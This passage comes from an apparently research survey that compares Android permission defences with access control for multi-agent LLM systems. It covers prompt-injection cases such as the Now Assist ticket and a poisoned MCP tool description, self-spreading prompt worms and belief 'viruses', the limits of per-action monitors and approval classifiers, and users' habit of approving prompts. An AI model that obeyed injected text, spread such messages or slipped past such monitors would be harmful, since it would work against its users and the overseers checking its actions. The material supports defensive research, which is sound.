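These figures don't show how often the auditor would accuse an agent when none was malicious. The researchers told it that exactly one of the four agents was malicious and that it had to name one even if none stood out, so a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. They also assumed that malicious agents don't work together. Because each agent receives the full history, a restaurant that used this system with a supplier would have to reveal its earlier steps.

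### The author of an injected instruction is not in the chain

Cryptographic checks detected the agent that rewrote the user's task, because the altered version no longer matched the signed original. The agent that gave a false answer was entitled to answer and signed its message correctly, so these checks could not detect it. Only the language model that read the contents could identify it, and only after the user had received the answer.

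Injected text poses a similar problem even when every agent is honest. In the attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist, a valid chain would have listed the administrator, the agent that categorised tickets and the agent that read a confidential ticket, all of which were authorised. It would not have listed the attacker, who only wrote a ticket that an agent later read. Quire's list has the same gap because it names the apps that made requests but omits any app whose reply influenced those requests.

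A chain of signatures can therefore prove who passed a request on, but it can't rule out that someone else's text influenced the request. Conflux, which checks the permissions of everyone whose information influenced an action, would have checked the ticket author's permissions too. To do this, it needs a record of what each agent has read, which the signatures don't provide.

Narrow tokens would still have helped ServiceNow's customers. If the administrator's request had produced a token for the attacker's ticket alone, the second agent could not have opened the confidential one, whatever instructions the text contained. Narrow tokens help less when the attacker wants something the token allows. If a supplier's message leads the payment agent to pay $50 for $20 worth of tomatoes, every signature is valid and the payment is within the limit.

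## Rules enforced across the whole system

Signatures and narrowly scoped tokens apply to one request at a time, so they can miss harm that arises only when two components combine actions that each is allowed to take on its own.

### Collusion between apps

Soundcomber, a demonstration attack on Android, split its work between two malicious apps, neither of which exceeded its permissions. One app had permission to record audio and to learn when a phone call was under way. It captured a credit card number that the user spoke during a call and passed it to the other app, which had permission to use the Internet and could send the number to the attacker.

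This is collusion. Let Z be a set of permissions that is dangerous in combination, such as recording audio and using the Internet. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, describe apps A and B as colluding when they can communicate and

Z ⊈ P(A) and Z ⊈ P(B), but Z ⊆ P(A) ∪ P(B).

Defences designed for honest deputies fail against colluding apps because both apps are malicious. Under Quire, the second app can leave the first off the list of callers. Under IPC Inspection, the instance that loses its permissions can pass the data to another instance of the same app.

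Checks on single calls don't help either. Android lets the first app use the microphone because it has permission, lets it message the second app because that app accepts messages, and lets the second app go online because it has permission to do so. Fragkaki, Bauer and colleagues, in *Modeling and Enhancing Android's Permission System* (2012), showed formally that Android enforces the conditions each component sets for its immediate callers. They also wanted a system-wide guarantee that Android does not provide: adding an app without a permission should create no new chain of calls to a component protected by that permission, unless a policy allows the chain.

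### How many pairs of apps could leak data

In 2017, Danfeng Yao's group at Virginia Tech and a colleague at Southern Illinois University searched for such pairs among 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were popular apps from Google Play and the rest known malware (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, *Collusive Data Leak and More*). Their tool, DIALDroid, examined each app once, recording which private data the app put into its intents and what it did with data from incoming intents. It then used a database to match senders with receivers. The Google Play apps produced these results.

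| What the receiving app could do | Pairs of apps | Different senders |
|---|---|---|
| Get data it had no permission to read, and pass it on | 16,712 | 33 |
| Get data it had permission to read, and pass it on | 6,783 | 21 |
| Get data it had no permission to read, without passing it on | 1,032,321 | 62 |

The number of pairs is much less alarming than it looks. Every pair used an implicit intent, so one careless sender formed a pair with each app whose filter matched. One Muslim prayer-times app sent the user's location in an intent that 1,540 other apps could accept. "Passing on" also included writing to the phone's log or to an app's stored settings. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data that left by network or text message, the count in the first row fell to 325 pairs and the second to 19.

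Bosu and colleagues also read the code of ten pairs of apps. In five, the receiving app's manifest declared that it accepted data its code could not process, so the leak would probably not have happened. They could not tell whether any developer had intended a leak. Malware made up 9% of all the apps but sent the data in 52% of the leaks. This hints at deliberate collusion, but the study is better evidence of careless use of intents.

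### XManDroid: rules about paths

To stop collusion, a monitor has to know which apps have already been in contact. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2011), in *XManDroid*, modified Android to keep this record as a graph. Each node is an app, or several apps that share a sandbox, and each edge is a contact that the system has allowed. When an app tries to contact another:

1. Android checks permissions as usual.
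2. If Android would allow the contact, XManDroid checks whether the new edge would complete a path that breaks a rule.
3. If it would, XManDroid blocks the contact. Otherwise it adds the edge to the graph.

One of the seven sample rules prevents apps that can read the phone's location from communicating with apps that can use the network. Another requires the user's confirmation before an app without permission to send text messages can send one through another app.

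Nearly every app contacts Android's own services, which all run under one user ID. If XManDroid had treated them as a single node, almost every app would have had a path to every other. It therefore gives each service and system database its own node, and its design also records which app wrote each value. If a rule separates two apps, neither can read a contact that the other has saved. The same method blocks covert channels, in which one app signals to another by changing something harmless, such as the phone's volume.

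XManDroid stopped all seven attacks in Bugiel and colleagues' tests, including versions of Soundcomber that signalled through the volume, screen and vibration settings. But when 20 students tried 50 ordinary apps, it blocked 98 of 3,824 communications, and all 98 were false alarms. The students noticed the effect on their apps. An alternative home screen caused 29 of the false alarms because it held many permissions and had to start other apps. Another 62 came from the system settings and the power service. The researchers expected to avoid these by filtering individual values, which the tested version could not yet do.

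A check at installation would have been far worse. Under the same rules, it would have flagged conflicts between each of the 50 apps and 27 others on average, because it has to cover every contact that could take place.

### Files and sockets

XManDroid worked in Android's middleware, the layer that delivers intents. Apps can bypass this layer by sharing a file or opening a local network connection, both of which the Linux kernel handles. The 2012 version by Bugiel and colleagues therefore added checks in the kernel. When an app tries to read a shared file or connect to a local socket, the kernel can query the middleware for a decision. The graph also contains files and sockets, so a path can run from one app through a file to another app.

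This version detected every attack in the researchers' tests, including one that used a file and one that used a local connection. They then had 25 students use 50 apps and were surprised to find no false alarms. The apps made this easy because none of them exchanged data through files or local sockets, and they seldom contacted each other directly except to open a screen or share content. The researchers had also added a rule that let apps start one another with an intent that carried no extra data, which would have helped avoid false alarms from home screens.

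Both systems did well against attacks that their designers had reproduced and written rules for. The absence of false alarms is also unlikely to carry over to agents, which often work in the same folders and routinely exchange messages.

### SEAgent: a graph of agents and tools

Ji and colleagues cite the 2012 system in the January 2026 paper that introduced SEAgent. Their graph has nodes for users, agents, tool calls and the document databases that agents search. Each edge represents an instruction, message or result that went from one node to another. In their example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message, and the message contains an instruction to have a second agent uninstall Slack. When the second agent tries to uninstall it, the graph shows that the request came through the first agent.

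Rules refer to labels instead of particular tools. Each tool has five labels:

- what it acts on: the local system, an external service or a physical device;
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how sensitive the operation is: low, moderate or high;
- whether its output is general or personal;
- whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered", meaning that it might contain an attack.

Agents are either trusted or unfiltered. Databases have labels for both trust and privacy.

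The policy against confused deputies has three lines:

1. `Goal deny` gives the outcome: SEAgent blocks the call.
2. `Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B` describes a flow of information from an agent, A, to a tool, B. The star stands for whatever lies between them.
3. `Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")` limits the policy to cases in which A is unverified and B has moderate or high sensitivity.

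This policy keeps the third-party search agent from getting the front door unlocked. Ji and colleagues intend it to cover indirect paths in general, but their published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. A developer who implements it should make sure the star can stand for any number of agents.

A policy can also have the goal "allow" or "ask". For "ask", SEAgent shows the user the path and the reason for concern. The user can refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern. If the user chooses to always allow it, SEAgent writes a new, very specific policy. SEAgent tries specific policies before general ones and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the action.

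SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each user request. Otherwise a web search in the morning would make an unrelated task in the afternoon look suspicious. To give agents memory across requests, it stores past requests and tool results with their origins. A language model selects the entries relevant to a new request, and SEAgent puts their origins back into the graph. An instruction retrieved from memory therefore keeps a link to its source, which IPC Inspection could not provide.

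### What the tests of SEAgent measured

With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, another benchmark for injected instructions. Without protection, 39.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 7.2% to 80.0% on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack.

Both benchmarks test single agents. Ji and colleagues offer only the smart lock case study for attacks between agents. They also ran SEAgent on a benchmark with teams of five and nine agents, but without labels or policies, because a language model simulated the tools. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about chains of agents, which are the main reason to keep a graph. The policies also suited the tests. InjecAgent's data-theft attacks all send the data out by Gmail, and one SEAgent policy specifically blocks email after an agent has read sensitive personal data.

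Ji and colleagues measured usefulness with API-Bank, a set of everyday tool-use tasks. They compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model under a central planner. The table shows how often the agents' tool calls and arguments were correct.

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
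| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

The largest gap between the two defences was 34 percentage points, on tasks with two tools. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged 18.3% of those tasks as attacks, while SEAgent wrongly flagged none. SEAgent ran without its memory in this comparison. In a second test with memory, it averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent.

Ji and colleagues do not report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed, although its restrictions would be most likely to reduce completion on those tasks. One of its policies blocks most consequential actions after an agent has read unfiltered external data. In Costa and colleagues' tests, comparable restrictions kept an ordinary agent from completing many tasks. SEAgent's low false alarm rate on API-Bank may partly reflect how rarely that benchmark's tasks combine outside text with sensitive actions.

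SEAgent raised two false alarms there, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the alarms, but it would also remove the protection against malicious edits, which anyone can make.

The 0% depends on Ji and colleagues' assumptions that tools come from a trusted source, which rules out a malicious MCP server, and that the labels are correct. It also depends on someone having foreseen each dangerous path, because SEAgent allows anything its policies don't cover. Blocking those cases by default would be safer, but it would also stop every harmless combination that nobody had thought to permit.

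### Restricting the order of calls

A system can list the permitted paths instead of the forbidden ones. Programs already use this defence, called control-flow integrity, against attackers who try to make them run code out of order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by defining control-flow integrity as keeping to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL keeps a single agent to such a plan.

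ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, does it for systems of several agents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Before the task begins, a language model draws up a graph of the calls that agents may make. For each edge, it also writes rules in ordinary language about when the call is acceptable.
2. During the task, conventional code checks each action against the graph.
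3. If the graph permits the action, a language model judges whether it also follows the rules for that edge.

For the tomato order, the graph might let the restaurant's agent read the stock, contact a supplier and then call the payment agent, but have no edge to an agent that can run code. Even a convincing false error report from the supplier could not add that edge.

The graph depends on the judgment of the model that writes it. That model receives only trusted information, so an attacker can't influence it directly, but it may permit too much. The gap then stays open for the whole task. The third step also relies on a model's judgment, so it is less certain than the second. As with CaMeL, fixing the order of calls does not protect their arguments, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also requires policies on the data in them.

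According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a version of CaMeL for several agents sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner as an instruction. Another recent design, SafeFlow, attaches risk labels to a graph of tasks, messages and tool events.

### Permitted actions that add up

A single agent can also cause harm through a series of permitted actions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had access to a calendar and a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but with no guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total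 prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

Some violations can't be detected from a complete record of one run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. In one run, the person has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the person has a confidential job interview at the same time as that meeting, and the assistant offers slot 11. The free slots are the same in both runs, and either offer would be allowed on its own. But if the assistant's choice depends on why the person is busy, anyone who knows the pattern can infer the reason from the offer.

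Pandey and colleagues write the requirement as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary input, hi is the sensitive information, D selects the part of hi that the purpose allows the agent to use, and α(obs) is the relevant part of what the agent discloses. If two runs have the same low and the same permitted part of hi, the relevant part of the disclosure must also be the same.

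No monitor, however capable, can enforce this condition by examining runs separately. Any single run satisfies the condition because it agrees with itself, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm must let every run through, including both runs in a violating pair.

Nine language models judged the scheduling assistant's actions step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three trials, but it also occasionally blocked a harmless version. When the same models saw both runs together, eight recognised the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17 of 30 trials.

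The proof shows what a monitor can miss, but not how often agents leak information this way. The scenarios were artificial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials. Pandey and colleagues suggest accepting some false alarms or comparing runs, either live or in a later audit. It may be simpler to prevent the problem by giving the assistant only the list of free slots.

They studied single agents, but a running total would presumably have to cover every agent that can disclose the same data. Otherwise two agents could each stay within the limit but together exceed it, much like colluding apps. SEAgent's policy language can describe a path between agents but cannot express a total.

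### Who writes the rules and labels

Bugiel and colleagues thought that writing XManDroid's rules required more security expertise than most users have. They wanted Android's developers to supply the rules with the system and update them in security patches. In 2012 they added that a company could write stricter rules for its employees' phones. In Sorbet, an extension of Android by Fragkaki and colleagues, app developers instead specify which flows of information their components allow. Developers know their own apps better than Google does, but they may overlook a threat, and a malicious developer has no reason to write an effective rule.

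Ji and colleagues recommend that tool developers or service providers assign SEAgent's labels, since they know how the tools work, while users can adapt the policies. In their tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. For 80 tools, the model's labels agreed closely with human ones overall (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.95) but less closely on sensitivity (0.77). For instance, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, but people rated it moderate because it could lead to a phishing site. With the model's label, the policies would have let an unverified agent use that tool.

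ControlValve has a model write new rules for every task, which saves labour but gives people less chance to review them. For a business that runs the same few tasks every day, it seems better to have a person check the rules once and then keep them fixed.

### Shared files and separate organisations

SEAgent's graph has no nodes for files. If one agent saves a note in a shared folder and another reads it, the graph shows one agent calling a writing tool and another calling a reading tool, but it doesn't connect the two calls, so the first agent's label is lost. The file also remains after SEAgent clears the graph following a request. Bugiel and colleagues dealt with the same problem on Android by adding files to the graph. Developers could do this for agents whose files all pass through one system, but it would raise more false alarms than on Android because agents routinely share files for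 legitimate reasons.

Agents in different organisations may not share a common system. The restaurant's monitor can record that an order went out and a reply came back, but A2A hides the tools and any other agents that the supplier's agent uses. The restaurant therefore has to give everything the supplier's agent sends the same label. If that label is "unfiltered", SEAgent's policy against confused deputies stops the restaurant's agent from paying after it has read the supplier's reply. The policy no longer prevents an instruction in the reply from triggering a payment if the label is "trusted".

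The supplier could send signed labels with its reply, but the restaurant would have to trust that the labels were accurate. A more practical solution is to keep the supplier unfiltered and change the outcome for payments from "deny" to "ask". The owner then sees the price and recipient before any money moves, and the protection depends on how carefully the owner reads them.

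## Declared permissions and user approval

Android has always depended on users to read such requests, and researchers have measured how carefully they do it.

### The manifest and approval at installation

Until 2015, users saw the permissions in an app's manifest only once, just before installing the app. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. The store grouped an app's requests under large headings such as "Services that cost you money". Each permission had a smaller label, which users had to tap to see an explanation.

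A manifest sets an upper limit on an app's permissions that the operating system can enforce, but developers tended to set the limit too high. *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) explains that Google's documentation often left developers guessing which permissions an operation required. They had reason to request too many, because an app fails without a permission it needs, while an unnecessary permission caused them no obvious trouble.

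BlackBerry phones instead prompted users for approval while an app was running. Each app started with a default set of permissions, and when it tried to do something outside that set, the user could allow it once, always or never. The user learned more about what the app was doing but had to answer more questions. Refusing often broke the app because developers had not written it to work with only some of its permissions.

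### How many users read the list

Felt, Ha and colleagues studied how users approve permissions when they install apps in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed users included in the results, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but ignored them, and ten had never noticed them.

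The survey also asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do. Only eight of 302 people answered all three questions correctly. The scoring was strict, since a correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones. 53% of answers included at least one right option. But some mistakes were serious. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it could place calls.

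Three of the participants who ignored the permissions said they used to read them. Felt and colleagues suggest that these participants had grown tired of the warnings, which appeared for about 90% of apps. Another participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it. A fifth of the laboratory group knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers saw some hope in this because these users could warn others in the store's reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read.

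### Approval at the moment of use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved the approval of dangerous permissions to when an app first needs them, so the user can judge a request by what the app is doing. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often apps use their permissions and whether users would agree to that use.

In one study, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android for a week, and the phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. In 75% of requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Most requests were harmless, such as checks for a network connection. But apps also read locations, browser histories and text messages, or sent texts, about 213 times an hour per person. Asking the user each time would have meant a prompt every 17 seconds.

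Asking only the first time avoids this, but the approval then covers situations the user has never considered. For example, someone may let an app read their location while looking at a map, and the app may keep reading it with the screen off. At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. The participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. About half of their objections were that the app did not need the data. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

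Participants made these judgments in hindsight, when asked directly about blocking access, so people might refuse less often when they are busy with something else. Android 11 later narrowed some approvals by letting users grant one-time access to the location, camera or microphone.

### What MCP servers have access to

MCP has no central permission checks, and a server running on the user's computer can usually do whatever the user can. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found that 1,438 servers (56%) used the network, 1,237 (48%) used system functions such as starting other programs, 613 (24%) used files and 25 worked with memory directly. The paper calls these uses threats, but some are necessary, such as a weather tool's use of the network, so the figures don't measure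 how many servers are dangerous.

### AgentBound: a manifest for MCP servers

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, brought an Android-style manifest to MCP servers. Their system, which they first presented in October 2025, works in three steps:

1. The server's developer supplies a manifest with a short description and a list of capabilities, such as reading files, using the network or running commands. The researchers adapted the list of possible capabilities from Android's permissions and dropped those that make sense only on a phone, such as access to body sensors.
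2. When the server starts, the agent turns these capabilities into specific permissions, such as read-only access to one folder or a connection to one web address. The user approves them. If the agent requests something that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops.
3. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges, and adds only what the user has approved. A firewall blocks all other addresses.

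AgentBound therefore combines permissions declared in advance, as on Android, with approval at the time of use. The manifest of the restaurant's inventory server would list network access, and the owner would approve the address of the inventory system. The server could then neither read the owner's files nor send the stock figures elsewhere. A developer can put fixed permissions in the manifest, but the user has to approve variable ones, such as access to a folder, for every run. So far, AgentBound has detailed controls for files, the network and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords).

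Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. For each server, GPT-5 mini drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged them into one. Of the manifests for 296 popular servers, 83% listed outgoing network access and 74% listed reading files. The 74% is three times the share of servers that Li and colleagues found to use files, probably because the two groups used different methods and chose different servers.

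To check the manifests, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%) about whether a server needed a capability. Easy decisions, such as that a server does not need Bluetooth, inflate this figure, and only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. However, 23 of the 29 errors were missing capabilities, which would stop part of the server from working but would not make it less secure.

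The paper also reports an accuracy of 80.9% as judged by the servers' own developers, but this figure rests on very few replies. Of the 96 manifests the researchers sent out, developers accepted 17, rejected four and were still discussing four. The rest received no answer. One developer objected that a server which only contacted online services did not need permission to read files. The generated manifests thus sometimes request unnecessary permissions, as those written by Android developers did.

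### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. For example, a Google Maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, but the firewall allowed connections only to Google's. AgentBound also stopped a server written by the researchers from reading a private login key.

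The missed attacks stayed within the declared permissions. In one, a server provided the time, but its tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made through a separate cryptocurrency server. The time server needed no access to money for this, and the payment server contacted only an address it was allowed to use. This is a confused deputy attack. Android's manifests did not prevent such attacks either, because a manifest limits what a component can do by itself but not what it can get other components to do.

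The protection added only about 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to ordinary operations. The tests did not measure the burden on users, because a single tester gave all the approvals and the researchers had written or checked the manifests beforehand. A user who approves access to the whole disk to save time would get much less protection.

### The right permissions depend on the task

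Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app usually has a fixed set of functions. Its developer can therefore declare in advance which permissions it needs, and others can check the declaration against the code. An agent, however, gets its task from the user, often one sentence at a time.

In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on a particular GitLab issue saying that the work is done. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires the agent to read the discussion but not to comment. Nobody could have listed these permissions when the user installed the agent, except by allowing everything on GitLab.

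The same tool call can be right for one task and wrong for another. If a restaurant owner asks an agent to order tomatoes, the agent should be able to pay the supplier $50, but if the owner asks only for a comparison of prices, the same payment is a mistake or an attack. A manifest that lists the payment service permits the payment in both cases.

AgentBound's per-run approvals help with this, but a run may include several tasks. Software could instead work out new permissions from each request, as ToolFence and PACE do. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult after the first task, because the agent's context may by then contain untrusted text that could influence the new permissions.

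### Approval prompts in coding agents

The alternative is to ask the user about each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

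Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

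The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts its users less. But the decline over a session is what you would expect if people get used to approving, and it resembles what some of the Android users said about themselves.

Approval prompts can also lead users to switch off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found similar rules among a sizable minority of the company's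 own users. One user's settings always allowed the coding agent Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

### Fewer prompts

Letting an agent act freely within fixed limits can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that restricts which files and internet addresses Claude Code's shell commands can use. Claude Code prompts the user only when a command tries to exceed these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. But according to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers still run outside the sandbox. To restrict them too, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

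Both companies have also replaced most of the remaining prompts with a second model. Claude Code's "auto mode" allows harmless tools and edits within the project, and sends other actions to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

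OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it asked the user only three times.

The companies' tests of these reviewers gave the following results.

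| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Commands planted in prompts | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 83% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 90.3% |
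| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% |

In the first two rows, the only ones that are directly comparable, the testers refused six commands that auto mode would have allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

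Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. A classifier can be wrong, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company favours fixed limits on files, networks and programs over relying on prompts or models alone.

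### What the user knows and what the prompt leaves out

The best argument for asking the user is that software often cannot tell what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

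Users also seem to think more carefully about plans than about single actions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to perform single actions. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user can judge without knowing what each shell command does. The restaurant's owner may not understand a call to a payment service, but knows whether the kitchen needs tomatoes. It therefore seems better to ask the owner to approve the order once than to approve every step.

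Even an attentive user can be misled if the prompt does not show where a request came from. Delegation can hide this from a classifier too. When Claude Code's main agent gives a task to a subagent, the subagent receives the instruction as if it were the user's message, so everything in it appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the main agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task. When the subagent returns its results, a second check covers its actions, in case something it read has taken control of it. If this check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the results, but with a warning.

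OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that, in Codex, an approval request may come from a subagent while the user is looking at the main conversation. The prompt labels the subagent's thread, which the user can open before answering. The label identifies the agent requesting approval, but not the author of a web page or support ticket that prompted the action. SEAgent's prompts come closer to identifying that source by showing the path that led to the action, at least within one organisation.

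## Failures among agents that Android's record did not predict

Showing the owner where a request came from helps only if the trouble started with someone's request. Researchers have also found agents that break rules with no attacker involved, and messages that keep spreading after the attacker has gone. Little in the Android papers predicts these failures, which makes the failures a good test of how far the comparison holds.

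### Messages that get themselves repeated

Agents often read what other agents write, such as reports, shared files and emails. If a malicious text gets one agent to copy it into its output, an agent that reads that output may copy it too, and so on. The attacker has to reach only one agent, which can be the least protected.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Morris-II, an early demonstration of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. In a controlled test, researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. Over 20 hops between assistants, the malicious message copied itself and carried out its other malicious task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

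Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested the same idea on teams built from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the conversation. They also simulated a small town in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the message reached all 10 agents in about five turns, and all 50 in a larger town in about 11. It spread this far only when it also manipulated the agents' memory system into rating it as important, and otherwise the infection soon died out.

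Newer models vary a great deal in how easily beliefs spread among them. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave one agent in a team of six programming agents a belief to spread, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI. The harmless beliefs spread more easily. AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not among those based on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the beliefs spread less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

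In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a message survived only if the agent saved it to a file. Here the researchers also tested messages that made agents take actions such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

If an infected agent passes the message on in a fraction p of its meetings, the infection tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/p others. In the standard version of this experiment, p was about one half for agents infected during the experiment, so meeting three others would be enough.

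Beliefs often changed as they spread between agents. One about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. They kept passing it along, though a message that has changed this much is no longer much use to whoever started it.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their own files. The messages also failed to spread on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but none was very successful.

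This can happen even when agents do not talk to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants whose only connection was the documents their users exchanged. In its larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants based on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, and it required assistants that could contact an outside server.

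How the agents are connected also matters, but the effect depends on the attacker's goal. *MESA* (2026) measured how often corrupting one channel between agents made an attack succeed. In a customer service task, the average was about 35% when the agents worked in a chain and 10% when they formed a densely connected mesh, where other agents could correct the error. But when an attacker wants a message to reach as many agents as possible, as in the team of programmers, more connections give it more ways to spread.

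### Why intents do not spread this way

An address sent to a map app cannot make the app pass it on, because the data in an intent cannot act as an instruction. Some apps forward what they receive, for example when a user shares a link, but the next app also treats the link as data. The closest match on Android is intent redirection, in which an app launches a second intent hidden inside the first. This requires a particular flaw in each app along the way.

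Mobile defences would still help somewhat. A firewall like AgentBound's would block the outside server that *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on. Rules about which agents may contact each other, like XManDroid's for apps, could cut off the paths to the most powerful agents. Reducing an agent's permissions when it receives a message, as IPC Inspection did for apps, would leave an infected agent with fewer tools, but it could still repeat the message as long as it could write anything.

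Hiding untrusted text from the planner, as FIDES does, is more direct. But an agent can copy hidden text into a report without reading it, so the label has to reach the next agent too. The warning required the fewest resources and worked best in these tests. No Android defence resembles it, because an app's code cannot make use of general advice.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

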